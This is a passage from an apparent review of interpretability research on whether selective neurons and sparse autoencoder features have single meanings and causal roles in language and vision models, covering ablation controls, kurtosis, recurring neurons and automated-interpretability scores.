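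They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by the difference in activation between the two languages. With this ranking, the Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine models. Selection by response therefore worked at least as well as attribution for English and somewhat worse for Chinese. This is limited support for the idea that neurons that respond more to a language matter more for it. Whether a model seems to have English neurons can depend on the selection method, and with 12 test sentences per language, some of the differences may be noise.

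### Neurons for word senses

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, selected neurons by their response to a finer distinction, the senses of a word. For a word such as "bank", they compared each neuron's activations in sentences about finance and sentences about rivers. They divided the difference between the two averages by the spread and called a neuron sense-selective if this ratio was above 2. They called a neuron sense-blind if the ratio was below 0.5 and the neuron was active enough. In the four models for which they report these figures, fewer than 1% of the neurons in each layer were sense-selective.

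They ablated about 50 sense-selective neurons at the position of the word, replacing each neuron's activation with its average. As controls, they ablated sense-blind neurons and random neurons, with the same number in each layer. They measured the damage by how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. Ablating sense-selective neurons did 3 to 5 times as much damage as ablating either control set in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion.

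All the effects were small, with Kullback–Leibler divergences between 0.0001 and 0.001, where 0 means no change. The ratio may fall in larger models because preferences for a sense matter less there, or because 50 neurons are a smaller share of a larger layer. As both effects approach the level of noise, their ratio will also tend towards 1.

In GPT-2, they measured the damage to each sense separately, using perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

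| Neurons ablated | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. That figure averages a clear result for sense B with a doubtful one for sense A, where ablating random neurons changed perplexity more than ablating the neurons selective for sense A did, although in the opposite direction.

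Some neurons may also have been selected by chance. Each sense had between 5 and 15 sentences. With five sentences per sense, about 1% of neurons would score above 2 even if none had a real preference, assuming normally distributed activations. Including them would make the neurons that are sense-selective look less important than they are.

Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that prefer a single concept and found that luck can inflate selectivity scores. In one model, the best neurons scored about 6 on the examples used to find them but about 2 on new ones.

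### What a control set has to match

The table sorts these studies by how they selected neurons and lists their controls.

| Study | Selection | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Response (classifier weights) | Worst-matched neurons |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Response (sentences or non-words) | Random units from the whole model |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Response (two kinds of story or sum) | Random units and the least active units |
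| Ait Hou and Hwa | Response (two senses of a word) | Random and sense-blind neurons, matched by layer |
| Wu and colleagues | Attribution, then response | Random neurons, and damage to the other language |
| Han and colleagues | Attribution | Neurons for tasks in other domains |

A random control that matches only the number of neurons removed doesn't rule out other explanations. If most of the selected neurons are in one layer, removing them may do more damage because that layer is important. Drawing the random neurons from the same layers controls for this, but only when the layers are large enough to give a stable average.

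*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) shows how this can fail with attention heads, where each layer has far fewer heads than neurons. On one task, ablating the selected heads, which were concentrated in the first layer, lowered accuracy by 38 points. Ten random sets from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average, but the individual results ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, nearly twice the loss from ablating the selected heads.

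Activity matters too, because zeroing a neuron that is already at zero changes nothing. Suppose a French neuron is active on 5% of all tokens, all of them French, and a random neuron is also active on 5% of tokens, but in any kind of text. On French text, zeroing the French neuron may change its output at almost every token, while zeroing the random neuron changes its output at only 5% of them. Matching overall activity therefore doesn't match the size of the intervention.

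*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaced each language neuron's activation with its average for other languages, then moved random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the random neurons did about 1% as much damage as changing the language neurons. It also harmed the target language and other languages equally, whereas changing the language neurons mainly harmed their own language. The size of the change in standard deviations can't explain a gap that large, although the language neurons might still have larger outgoing weights or larger absolute activations.

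### Neurons behind a medical judgment

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, matched both layer and activity. They studied models that classify speakers as cognitively healthy or impaired from their spoken descriptions of a picture. They selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose firing frequency differed most between the two groups of speakers, with a separate set for each group.

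Five of the eight models met the criteria for this analysis. For seven of the 24 sets of neurons, ablation shifted the model's judgments significantly more than it did for 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. In Kimi-Audio, ablating the neurons selective for healthy speakers changed 88% of the model's correct "healthy" judgments to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

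Zhao and colleagues then compared the eight sets with the largest effects to neurons that were similar in layer, firing frequency and average activation. Six of the eight still had significantly larger effects than the matched neurons. This is some of the best evidence that neurons chosen by response can influence a model more than equally active neurons do, but most of the 24 sets failed the first test.

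They used only recordings that the model had judged correctly and with some confidence, so the model was about to answer "impaired" for every "impaired" recording. The selected neurons may therefore reflect the model's judgment more than the speaker's condition. They would still be causally important, but the method would be closer to selection by attribution.

Zhao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect impairment from the activations of the selected neurons. On the first collection of recordings, the classifiers had areas under the ROC curve of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But classifiers trained on random neurons from the same layers did about as well. Information about impairment was spread widely through the models, though a few small sets of neurons had an unusually large influence on the answer.

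## Whether selectivity scores match judgments of single meaning

Researchers often treat a high selectivity score as a sign that a unit is monosemantic, because computing a score takes much less effort than judging meaning. This only works if the units with high scores are also the ones a careful reader would say respond to one coherent thing. Several studies from 2026 test this for neurons in large models and for the features of sparse autoencoders. Most of them also use a proxy for the judgment of meaning, such as a language model's assessment of a neuron's strongest activations.

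### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

The kurtosis of a neuron's activations is high if the neuron fires rarely and strongly. Vocabulary kurtosis instead describes what a neuron in a language model writes, and researchers can compute it from the weights without running any text through the model:

1. Take the neuron's output weights, which are one number for each coordinate of the residual stream. Whenever the neuron fires, the model multiplies these numbers by its activation and adds them to the stream.
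2. Compare the output weights with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these vectors in its last step, where it multiplies each one with the residual stream, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to score the possible next tokens. The same calculation on a neuron's output weights gives one score per token, which is how strongly the neuron directly promotes or suppresses that token.
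3. Compute the kurtosis of these scores over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a neuron's scores for them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so their excess kurtosis is 0. If the scores of 50 city names rise to 10 while the others stay the same, the excess kurtosis becomes about 7.7.

As with activation kurtosis, the score would be the same if the 50 tokens were chosen at random, or if half were city names and half cooking verbs. Vocabulary kurtosis also doesn't measure any effect the neuron has through later layers. A neuron that responds only to French text and passes this information to another layer could have a single clear meaning but a vocabulary kurtosis near 0.

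### Concept vectors and random neurons

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested vocabulary kurtosis on neurons whose meaning was already known. Hong and colleagues had found these neurons, which they called concept vectors, in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The neurons strongly promote tokens related to a single concept, and ablating them made the models worse at producing knowledge about that concept.

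Avrahamy and colleagues compared the concept vectors with random neurons. The median concept vector had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. Depth can't explain the difference, because the random neurons came from the same layers as the concept vectors.

A neuron with high kurtosis may still be unlikely to be a concept vector. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B are concept vectors. The top 10% by kurtosis would contain 100 of those 1,000 neurons, and only about five would be concept vectors. Some of the other 95 might have a single meaning that nobody has catalogued, but the comparison can't show how many.

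The agreement also arises partly because concept vectors are identified by a clear pattern in their token scores, and vocabulary kurtosis is computed from the same scores. A neuron that responds to one concept without directly promoting related words would probably be missing from the list and have low kurtosis too.

### Raising a neuron's kurtosis

Avrahamy and colleagues then used kurtosis to split up neurons that seem to have several meanings. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weights and looks for a nearby direction with a higher vocabulary kurtosis. It minimizes

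loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis) + (1 − cosine similarity to the original weights)

where λ sets the balance between high kurtosis and staying close to the neuron. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, 50 times for each set of weights. It also masks "glitch tokens", which the model rarely saw in training. Their vectors can be extremely long or short, so they can produce high kurtosis without any meaning.

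Avrahamy and colleagues tested whether these directions have a meaning by having a language model describe each one, then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more on average than the others. They did this for 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of the directions passed, compared with 33% to 49% for matching features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. On Gemma-2, repeatedly taking a neuron's top tokens without searching for a new direction did no better than chance, so reading off the top tokens is not enough to explain the result.

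This is better evidence for kurtosis than the comparison with concept vectors, because the method deliberately raises kurtosis and then tests for meaning with a different measure, the neuron's responses to text. But more than half of the directions failed this test in both Gemma layers. The test also checks only whether the description fits, so a direction could pass even if it has a second meaning that the description leaves out.

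### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Another possible sign that a neuron is meaningful is that it reappears in a separately trained model. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues used this idea to find important units in translation models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for such neurons in small GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, the universal neurons were a small set with high vocabulary kurtosis, concentrated in the middle and late layers.

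Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to much larger models with different designs and training data. They call neurons that recur across models Rosetta Neurons. To find them, they ran two language models on about 10 million tokens of text and computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of neurons, one from each model. Two neurons matched if each was the other's most strongly correlated neuron. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at a token boundary in both models.

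For vision, they matched image generators with models trained to analyse images. They generated 50,000 images, recorded the generator's activations and ran the same images through the other model.

The language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and had from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The vision models had from about 80 million to 5 billion. In both cases, the number of recurring neurons followed a power law:

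recurring neurons = *c* × (total neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. With ten times as many neurons, a model would have three to five times as many recurring ones, so their share of the total would fall to between a third and a half of what it was.

The fits have *R*² around 0.99, but each line has only three to six points, and a straight line on logarithmic axes often fits a few rising points well. The evidence that growth is slower than proportional is stronger, because this pattern held for every combination of model families, regardless of how strict the matching rule was.

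Dravid and colleagues also checked that the matches weren't due to chance from comparing huge numbers of neurons. Untrained models had few matches and showed no trend with size. When they shuffled one trained model's activations so that the paired activations no longer came from the same text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

Matches with one family of image models, DINOv3, didn't rise steadily with size, although those with its predecessor, DINOv2, did. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints on DINOv3's internal activations during training changed how its neurons represent features. The growth in recurring neurons may therefore depend on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

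### Why the recurring share might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a simple model of superposition. In this model, the *r*th most important feature has importance proportional to 1/*r*^β, with β above 1.

Each feature has an isolation score *s*. In the neuron that represents the feature best, *s* is the variation caused by that feature divided by the variation caused by everything else. Isolating a feature lowers the network's loss, but with diminishing returns, and the total isolation available is proportional to the number of neurons. The best way to divide it is

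*s* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off *r*₀, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/β. The table works this out for β = 2, with one unit of isolation per neuron.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Features with some isolation | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Features with *s* of at least 3 | About 50 | About 500 |
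| Isolation of the tenth feature | About 100 | About 10,000 |

The larger network has ten times as many well-isolated features as the smaller one, but they take up one tenth the share of its neurons. Features that were already isolated in the smaller network become much purer. The remaining features stay mixed in ways that differ between networks, so the neurons that carry them are hard to match. The model therefore predicts that only neurons that recur across networks become more selective with size.

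The power law is weak support for this explanation, since β can be chosen to fit any exponent between 0 and 1. Dravid and colleagues also ran a simulation that reproduced the predicted trends, but they built the predicted isolation scores into the artificial activations. The simulation therefore shows only that their matching method would detect such a pattern if trained networks divided their neurons this way.

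### The stand-ins for a single meaning

To test the prediction, Dravid and colleagues measured single meaning differently for each kind of model. For language models, they used vocabulary kurtosis, computed with cosine similarity so that the length of a token's vector doesn't affect the result. In Pythia, the average kurtosis of recurring neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell and stayed near 0. OPT and Qwen-2.5 showed the same pattern.

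These averages don't account for depth. Avrahamy and colleagues found that high vocabulary kurtosis is concentrated in the middle and final layers, so part of the gap may be due to depth if the recurring neurons lie in different layers from the rest. The recurring neurons occur throughout the models, but unevenly and without a consistent pattern across sizes. A few neurons with extreme kurtosis could also raise an average a lot.

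For vision models, GPT-5.4, a language model that can read images, judged whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single visual feature. The judgments were based on the 20 images that activated the neuron most, with maps of where the neuron was active. The test covered five sets of 100 recurring neurons and five sets of 100 others at each model size. As model size increased, the share judged monosemantic rose for recurring neurons and fell for the others.

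The prompt made it easy to judge a neuron monosemantic, since the single feature could be a texture, an abstract idea or something hard to name. When GPT-5.4 saw more images, it judged fewer neurons monosemantic, but the gap between the two groups stayed about the same, so the gap is more reliable than either percentage. The evidence also comes only from each neuron's strongest activations, as in the tests that led Elhage and colleagues to doubt their own SoLU results.

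Dravid and colleagues tested their judge, GPT-5.4, with a prediction task. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it had to pick out the next five from a set that also contained five images from the bottom half of the neuron's activations. It was right for 79% of the images, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that GPT-5.4 detects real patterns, but it could also succeed on a neuron that responds to both boats and guitars by recognizing both. The task therefore doesn't test the yes-or-no judgment of single meaning that the main result depends on.

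Vocabulary kurtosis describes what a neuron writes, whereas GPT-5.4 judged what it responds to. Dravid and colleagues didn't compare the two on the same neurons, so we can't tell from their results whether the measures agree. They accept that "monosemantic" depends on the level of detail, since a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning if they are counted as mammals and two if they are counted as species. They therefore present the scores as evidence about trends in populations of neurons, not as a definition of single meaning.

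### Two neurons labelled JavaScript

In an experiment that used known labels instead of a stand-in, Dravid and colleagues took two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, one recurring and one not. A language model had written a description related to JavaScript for each neuron, based on its strongest activations. Dravid and colleagues used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, choosing the functions with the highest average activation.

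Each selection's F1 score combines how much of the selection was JavaScript with how much of the JavaScript it included. The recurring neuron scored 0.98, the second neuron 0.09 and a random selection 0.06. The second neuron also responded strongly to other web code, such as PHP.

Two neurons with similar descriptions of their top activations differed greatly in selectivity. The comparison covers only one neuron of each kind, so it doesn't show that labels for recurring neurons are generally accurate.

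On average, recurring neurons were more specialized in larger Pythia models. Their strongest activations came more from code and mathematics and less from ordinary prose. Other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models had the same training data.

### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

Because many neurons seem to have several meanings, researchers often study the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. An SAE feature has an activation for every input, so it can be scored for selectivity like a unit, but again a high score may not show that it has a single meaning.

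*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) describes two earlier scores. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) uses inputs with labelled concepts and measures how a classifier's performance changes when features are removed or added. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) needs no labels. A separate model, called an encoder, turns each image that activates a feature into a list of numbers. MS is the average cosine similarity between these lists, with more weight on images that activate the feature strongly.

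The problem with MS is that its scores depend on which encoder is used to measure how similar images are. Filus and Pokuciński found an average similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A feature that fired for random images would therefore get an MS of roughly 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. When they scored the same SAEs with all three encoders, CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

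Their own measure, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), uses only the SAE. They count a feature as active for an image if its activation is above its average in training. For two images that activate the feature being scored, they compare the full sets of active features, *A* and *B*:

overlap = (features in both *A* and *B*) / (features in *A* or *B*)

The TMS is the average overlap over many such pairs. Suppose a feature for wings is active in two pictures of birds, each with four active features. If wings, beak and feathers are active in both pictures, sky only in the first and tree only in the second, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Now suppose a feature responds to a boat in one picture and a guitar in another, again with four active features in each. If the pictures share no other active feature, the overlap is 1/7, or 0.14.

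Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models. For DINOv3, where MS is least inflated, the rank correlation between TMS and MS was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 SAEs. The correlation varied more for CLIP. One DINOv3 feature, whose top images mix animals, textures, boats and food, had a TMS of only 0.05 but an MS of about 0.3, higher than that of some more coherent features.

TMS measures whether a feature's images have similar contents, which isn't quite the same as having one meaning. A feature for the colour red might respond to cars, apples and sunsets, and get a low score because those pictures have little else in common. A feature that responded to both forks and wine glasses might get a high score, because both appear on dinner tables. Any flaws in the SAE's other features also affect the score. Its agreement with MS is evidence that it measures single meaning only to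 the extent that MS does.

| Score | What it needs | How a feature with several meanings could score well |
|---|---|---|
| FMS | Labelled concepts | Its other meanings aren't among the labels |
| MS | A separate encoder | The encoder makes most images look alike |
| TMS | Only the SAE | Its meanings occur in similar scenes |
| Automated interpretability | Language models to explain and predict | The explanation lists all the meanings |

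### A good explanation of five meanings

The last score in the table is the most common way to approximate human judgment for SAE features. One language model, the explainer, reads the inputs that activate a feature strongly and writes a short explanation. A second, the judge, uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on new inputs. The feature scores well if the predictions are accurate.

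Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the score depends heavily on which inputs the judge sees. They imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If the explanation mentions only Socrates and the judge sees 100 random tokens, there is a 99% chance that the feature fires on none of them. In that case the judge can predict "does not fire" every time and be perfectly accurate, so leaving out Los Angeles doesn't lower the score.

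In DAME, their alternative, the judge sees three inputs, one each from the feature's high, middle and low activations, and tries to rank them by activation. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. DAME also separates features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the SAE's total activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. The difference is small, but it persisted when they allowed longer explanations, compared features that fire equally often, or tried a different explainer and judge.

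Better questions still don't settle whether a feature has one meaning. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score shows that an explanation predicts the feature's activations, but not how many concepts the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to Portuguese cities, knitting terms, hexadecimal codes, tennis scores and apologies. An explanation that names all five takes about a dozen words, within DAME's limit of 15, and a judge could use it to predict the feature's activations very well.

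Automated interpretability measures whether a feature's description is accurate, so a polysemantic feature loses points only when the description leaves out one of its meanings. This can easily happen, because the explainer is given only strong activations and may miss meanings that activate the feature weakly. A feature with one meaning can also score badly if that meaning is hard to put into words. Zhang and Wang therefore treat a good score, including one from DAME, as evidence of a single meaning, not proof.

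They tested single meaning more directly on artificial data, where they had defined the concepts. In 210 small SAEs, they measured how often each feature fired only within one concept, without using a language model as a judge. The most dominant features again scored lower than the rest (*p* ≈ 10⁻¹²). This supports the pattern they found in language models, but the test needs a complete list of concepts, which nobody has for a real model.

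## What narrow tuning shows about a unit's role

A unit can pass every test of single meaning and still play no known part in what the network does. People often go from "this unit responds only to beds" to "we understand this unit" in one step, but the inference rests on a chain of separate claims:

1. The pictures that activate the unit most show beds.
2. The unit responds to beds and to little else.
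3. "Bed" is therefore the feature that the unit detects.
4. The network uses the unit to recognise beds.
5. We therefore understand what the unit does in the network.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it and can be false even when all the earlier ones are true. For example, the first claim is true of AlexNet's Monarch unit, but the second is not, because the unit also responds to many pictures of other things.

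In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions that people tend to make when they see the inputs that activate a unit most: that these inputs are typical of what activates the unit, that the unit handles a distinct part of the network's task, and that the whole network works the way this unit does. The last assumption can fail because of how researchers choose examples. Seeing the ten clearest units in a layer of 4,096 gives you very little information about the other 4,086.

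### Finding the right label

Generating the input that most activates a unit can suggest the wrong label for that unit. Leavitt and Morcos retell Huszár's example of a unit that responds to random noise, like static on an old television. The generated image may be a plain grey square. This could happen if the unit's activation depends on how probable an image is as a sample of noise. The most probable image has every pixel at the average value, which is grey, but real samples almost never look like that.

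A description based on real inputs can also be wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had found in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Another language model had described each feature from the text that activated it, without information about how the feature affected Llama's output.

One feature, described as "references to coffee", was also active for "coffin", apparently because both words start with "coff". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote about a coffin, and the modified one used words such as "casket". The modified model still wrote about a burial, so the feature seems to affect the choice of particular words, whatever their topic.

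Another feature, supposedly for exposure to hazards and influential experiences, also responded to exposure in photography, and suppressing it affected text about both senses of the word. A "Morocco" feature responded to other words containing "mor".

These are chosen examples from one model, so they don't show how common such features are. Ronge and colleagues also found features whose responses and effects both matched their descriptions, including features for regret, lists and hypothetical statements. A different coffee feature was active for coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and raising its activation made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a cocktail.

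Researchers can detect a wrong label by testing the unit on inputs that fit one candidate label but not another. "Coffee" and "words starting with coff" both fit a response to "coffee shop", but only the second fits a response to "coffin". Pictures of sofas with pillows and of bare mattresses would test the bed unit's label in the same way.

Ronge and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's definition, which says that a part of a model represents a concept if the part is active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the output. This rightly requires evidence about both responses and effects. But it doesn't require the part to be inactive for everything else, so a unit that responds to words starting with "coff" could still count as representing coffee.

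### What each kind of evidence supports

Even if a unit's label is right, the network may not use the unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and a magnet is needed to tell which. Similarly, two units can have identical activations for every picture although only one of them affects the next layer, so recording their activations would not tell them apart.

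Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels, following Judea Pearl's work on causation. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one. For the bed unit, the levels look like this:

| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Selectivity scores, top images, a classifier trained on activations | The unit tends to be active when there is a bed | The network uses the unit to recognise beds |
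| Intervention | Ablating or steering the unit on many pictures | Changing the unit changes the network's answers on pictures like these | The unit is the network's only way of recognising beds |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened for one particular picture | Without the unit, the network would not have called this picture a bedroom | The same is true of other bedrooms |

An activation can be associated with an output without causing it, because something else can cause both. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Activations in one layer may predict refusals well because an earlier layer influences those activations and, separately, the refusals.

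Interventions are stronger evidence of a unit's role than narrow tuning, but their results are also easy to overstate. Joshi and colleagues call a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour a "control handle". Such a direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and its effect may not come from the model's normal computation. Penalising selectivity during training is also an intervention, but it changes how the network learns, so it shows little about the role of a particular unit in a trained network.

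Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary ablation doesn't reach the counterfactual level, because it lacks a model of what should stay fixed. That seems too strict for a simple image classifier, which is deterministic after training. Running the same picture again with the unit set to zero shows exactly what the network would have answered in that case. It is harder to find out what the network would have answered if it hadn't recognised the bed, because other units may still carry information about it.

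Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers to see whether researchers' wording matched their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In a typical case, researchers write that a model "encodes" a property because a classifier can predict it from the model's activations. The count depends on how literally one takes such verbs, and Joshi and colleagues don't conclude that the findings themselves are unreliable.

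### Information in units without clear tuning

It is just as risky to assume that a unit without a clear preference has no role. Suppose unit T outputs the brightness of a picture, plus 2 if the picture contains a bed, and unit U outputs only the brightness. Subtracting U from T cancels the brightness and leaves 2 when there is a bed and 0 otherwise, so U can help the network detect beds even though its own output doesn't depend on them.

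| Picture | T | U | T − U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright bedroom | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Dark bedroom | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bright kitchen | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Dark kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |

U has the same average activation for bedrooms and kitchens, so its class selectivity index is 0, and you can't tell from its activation alone whether there is a bed. But if the network answers "bedroom" when T − U is above 1, it needs U, because with U fixed at zero it also classifies the bright kitchen as a bedroom.

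Joel Zylberberg has argued that untuned neurons in the brain can contribute to sensory coding. For instance, if a neuron has the same average response to every stimulus but shares random fluctuations with tuned neurons, later neurons can use its activity to cancel those fluctuations.

Other units respond to combinations of features, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Suppose a network sees a picture and one of two questions, "Is there a bed?" or "Is there no bed?". Unit P is 1 if the picture shows a bed, and unit Q is 1 if the network gets the first question. The right answer is "yes" when P and Q are equal, and no weighted sum of P and Q can separate those two cases from the other two. Adding a unit M, which is 1 only for a bed together with the first question, solves the problem:

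score for "yes" = 1 − P − Q + 2M

The score is 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. If you tested M with only the first question, you would take it for a perfect bed unit and miss what it contributes.

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The team could tell which kind of memory test a monkey was doing from the activity of the whole population, even after removing each cell's own preference for one kind of test. When the monkeys made mistakes, the population's activity had fewer independent dimensions.

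### SAE features that follow inputs or drive outputs

SAE features are meant to be easier to interpret than units, but what activates a feature can still differ from what the feature does. In 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues distinguished input features, which follow patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what it writes. Few features scored highly on both measures. Steering worked two to three times better after they filtered out features with low output scores.

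In the same year, Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the text that activates a feature often miss the feature's effect on the output. Descriptions based on the tokens the feature makes more likely captured this effect better, and combining the two kinds worked best.

#### Matches that never fire

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature can have the same direction as a known feature but be active on different inputs, because separate weights determine its direction and its activity. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that an active feature adds when the SAE reconstructs a layer's activations. Researchers often check whether an SAE has found a known feature by comparing the known direction with those in the decoder, but this doesn't test when the SAE's feature is active.

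Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy model that compressed 32 known features into 8 numbers and represented 22 of them well. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) counted as having found a feature if one of its 128 decoder directions had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the feature's direction. Bal then presented each known feature alone 500 times and checked whether the matching SAE feature became active.

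In the better of two SAEs, all 22 features had a match, but two of the features never activated their match, even though the similarities were above 0.999. This happened because the toy model stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and since its activations can't be negative, it responded to only one feature of the pair. The comparison ignored the sign, so the same SAE feature counted as a match for both. Taking the sign into account would have revealed the problem without any experiment.

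The silent matches could still be used for steering, but not for monitoring whether the feature is present. When Bal forced them to a negative value, the intended features changed 310 and 203 times as much as the other features on average. The encoder never produces negative values, so this is another case of steering with values that don't occur in normal use.

The rates for the worse SAE are much less reliable. According to Bal's abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold had inactive matches. But that figure is 17 out of all 22 best matches, whether or not they passed, and SAEs trained with those settings had typically found only about 11% of the features at that threshold. In a later run, 18 of the 22 matches passed, and three of those 18 were inactive.

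Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. Only seven had a match, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven was never active. Eight test prompts that contained the concept are far too few to estimate how common such matches are.

#### Steering with groups of features

Even a feature that affects the output may do only part of a task. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped SAE features from neighbouring layers if their activations rose and fell together over a prompt. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries.

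To steer the model from China to Nigeria, for example, they set the China group to zero and raised the Nigeria group. The steering succeeded if the model answered a question about China with the right answer for Nigeria. They also tried steering with only the most influential feature instead of the whole group.

| Change to the question | Success with groups | Success with one feature |
|---|---|---|
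| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The kind of fact | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

Groups of features worked better, but a single feature was usually enough. Part of the difference may come from changing more of the model at once. Deng and colleagues compared the two only for facts about countries. Steering with groups was much less successful for changing verbs, such as giving a past tense or a synonym, with success rates of 48%, 23% and 19%. Removing the verb groups also lowered accuracy on the questions about countries from 100% to 73%, so those groups weren't specific to verbs.

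The automatic descriptions did not reliably show which groups mattered. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For the questions about countries, Deng and colleagues therefore chose groups by how ablating them changed the model's answers.

#### When clarity and influence go together

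Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Knowledge Microscope* that features that are easier to describe can also have more influence. They asked Gemma-2 models for facts and compared SAE features with neurons that an existing method had identified as storing those facts. Ablating the features lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice as much as ablating the neurons. The features were also easier to explain. A language model's predictions of their activations had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual activations, around four times as high as for neurons.

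This comparison is good evidence that the features were more useful than neurons for studying these facts, but it doesn't show that SAE features with clearer meanings have more influence than other SAE features. Ablating a feature also meant replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, and errors in that reconstruction may have added to the damage.

### Selective units as hypotheses

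Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to turn claims about selective units into predictions that could be proved wrong. They also recommend distrusting especially striking pictures, measuring effects instead of inspecting examples, and testing with human subjects whether methods meant to help people understand networks do so.

They support this with the history of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered for a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights and found that many methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps tended to highlight edges whatever the network had learned, and they looked convincing because people also find edges important.

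To show what a testable claim looks like, Leavitt and Morcos improve one hypothesis in stages:

- **Very weak:** Selective units are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody could say what result would contradict this.
- **Weak:** If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective units. Finding some doesn't show that the network needs them.
- **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective units should lower accuracy.
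- **Strong:** If selectivity in single units is necessary, ablating units that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. If networks rely more on combinations of units, removing directions that represent curves should do more damage than removing single units.

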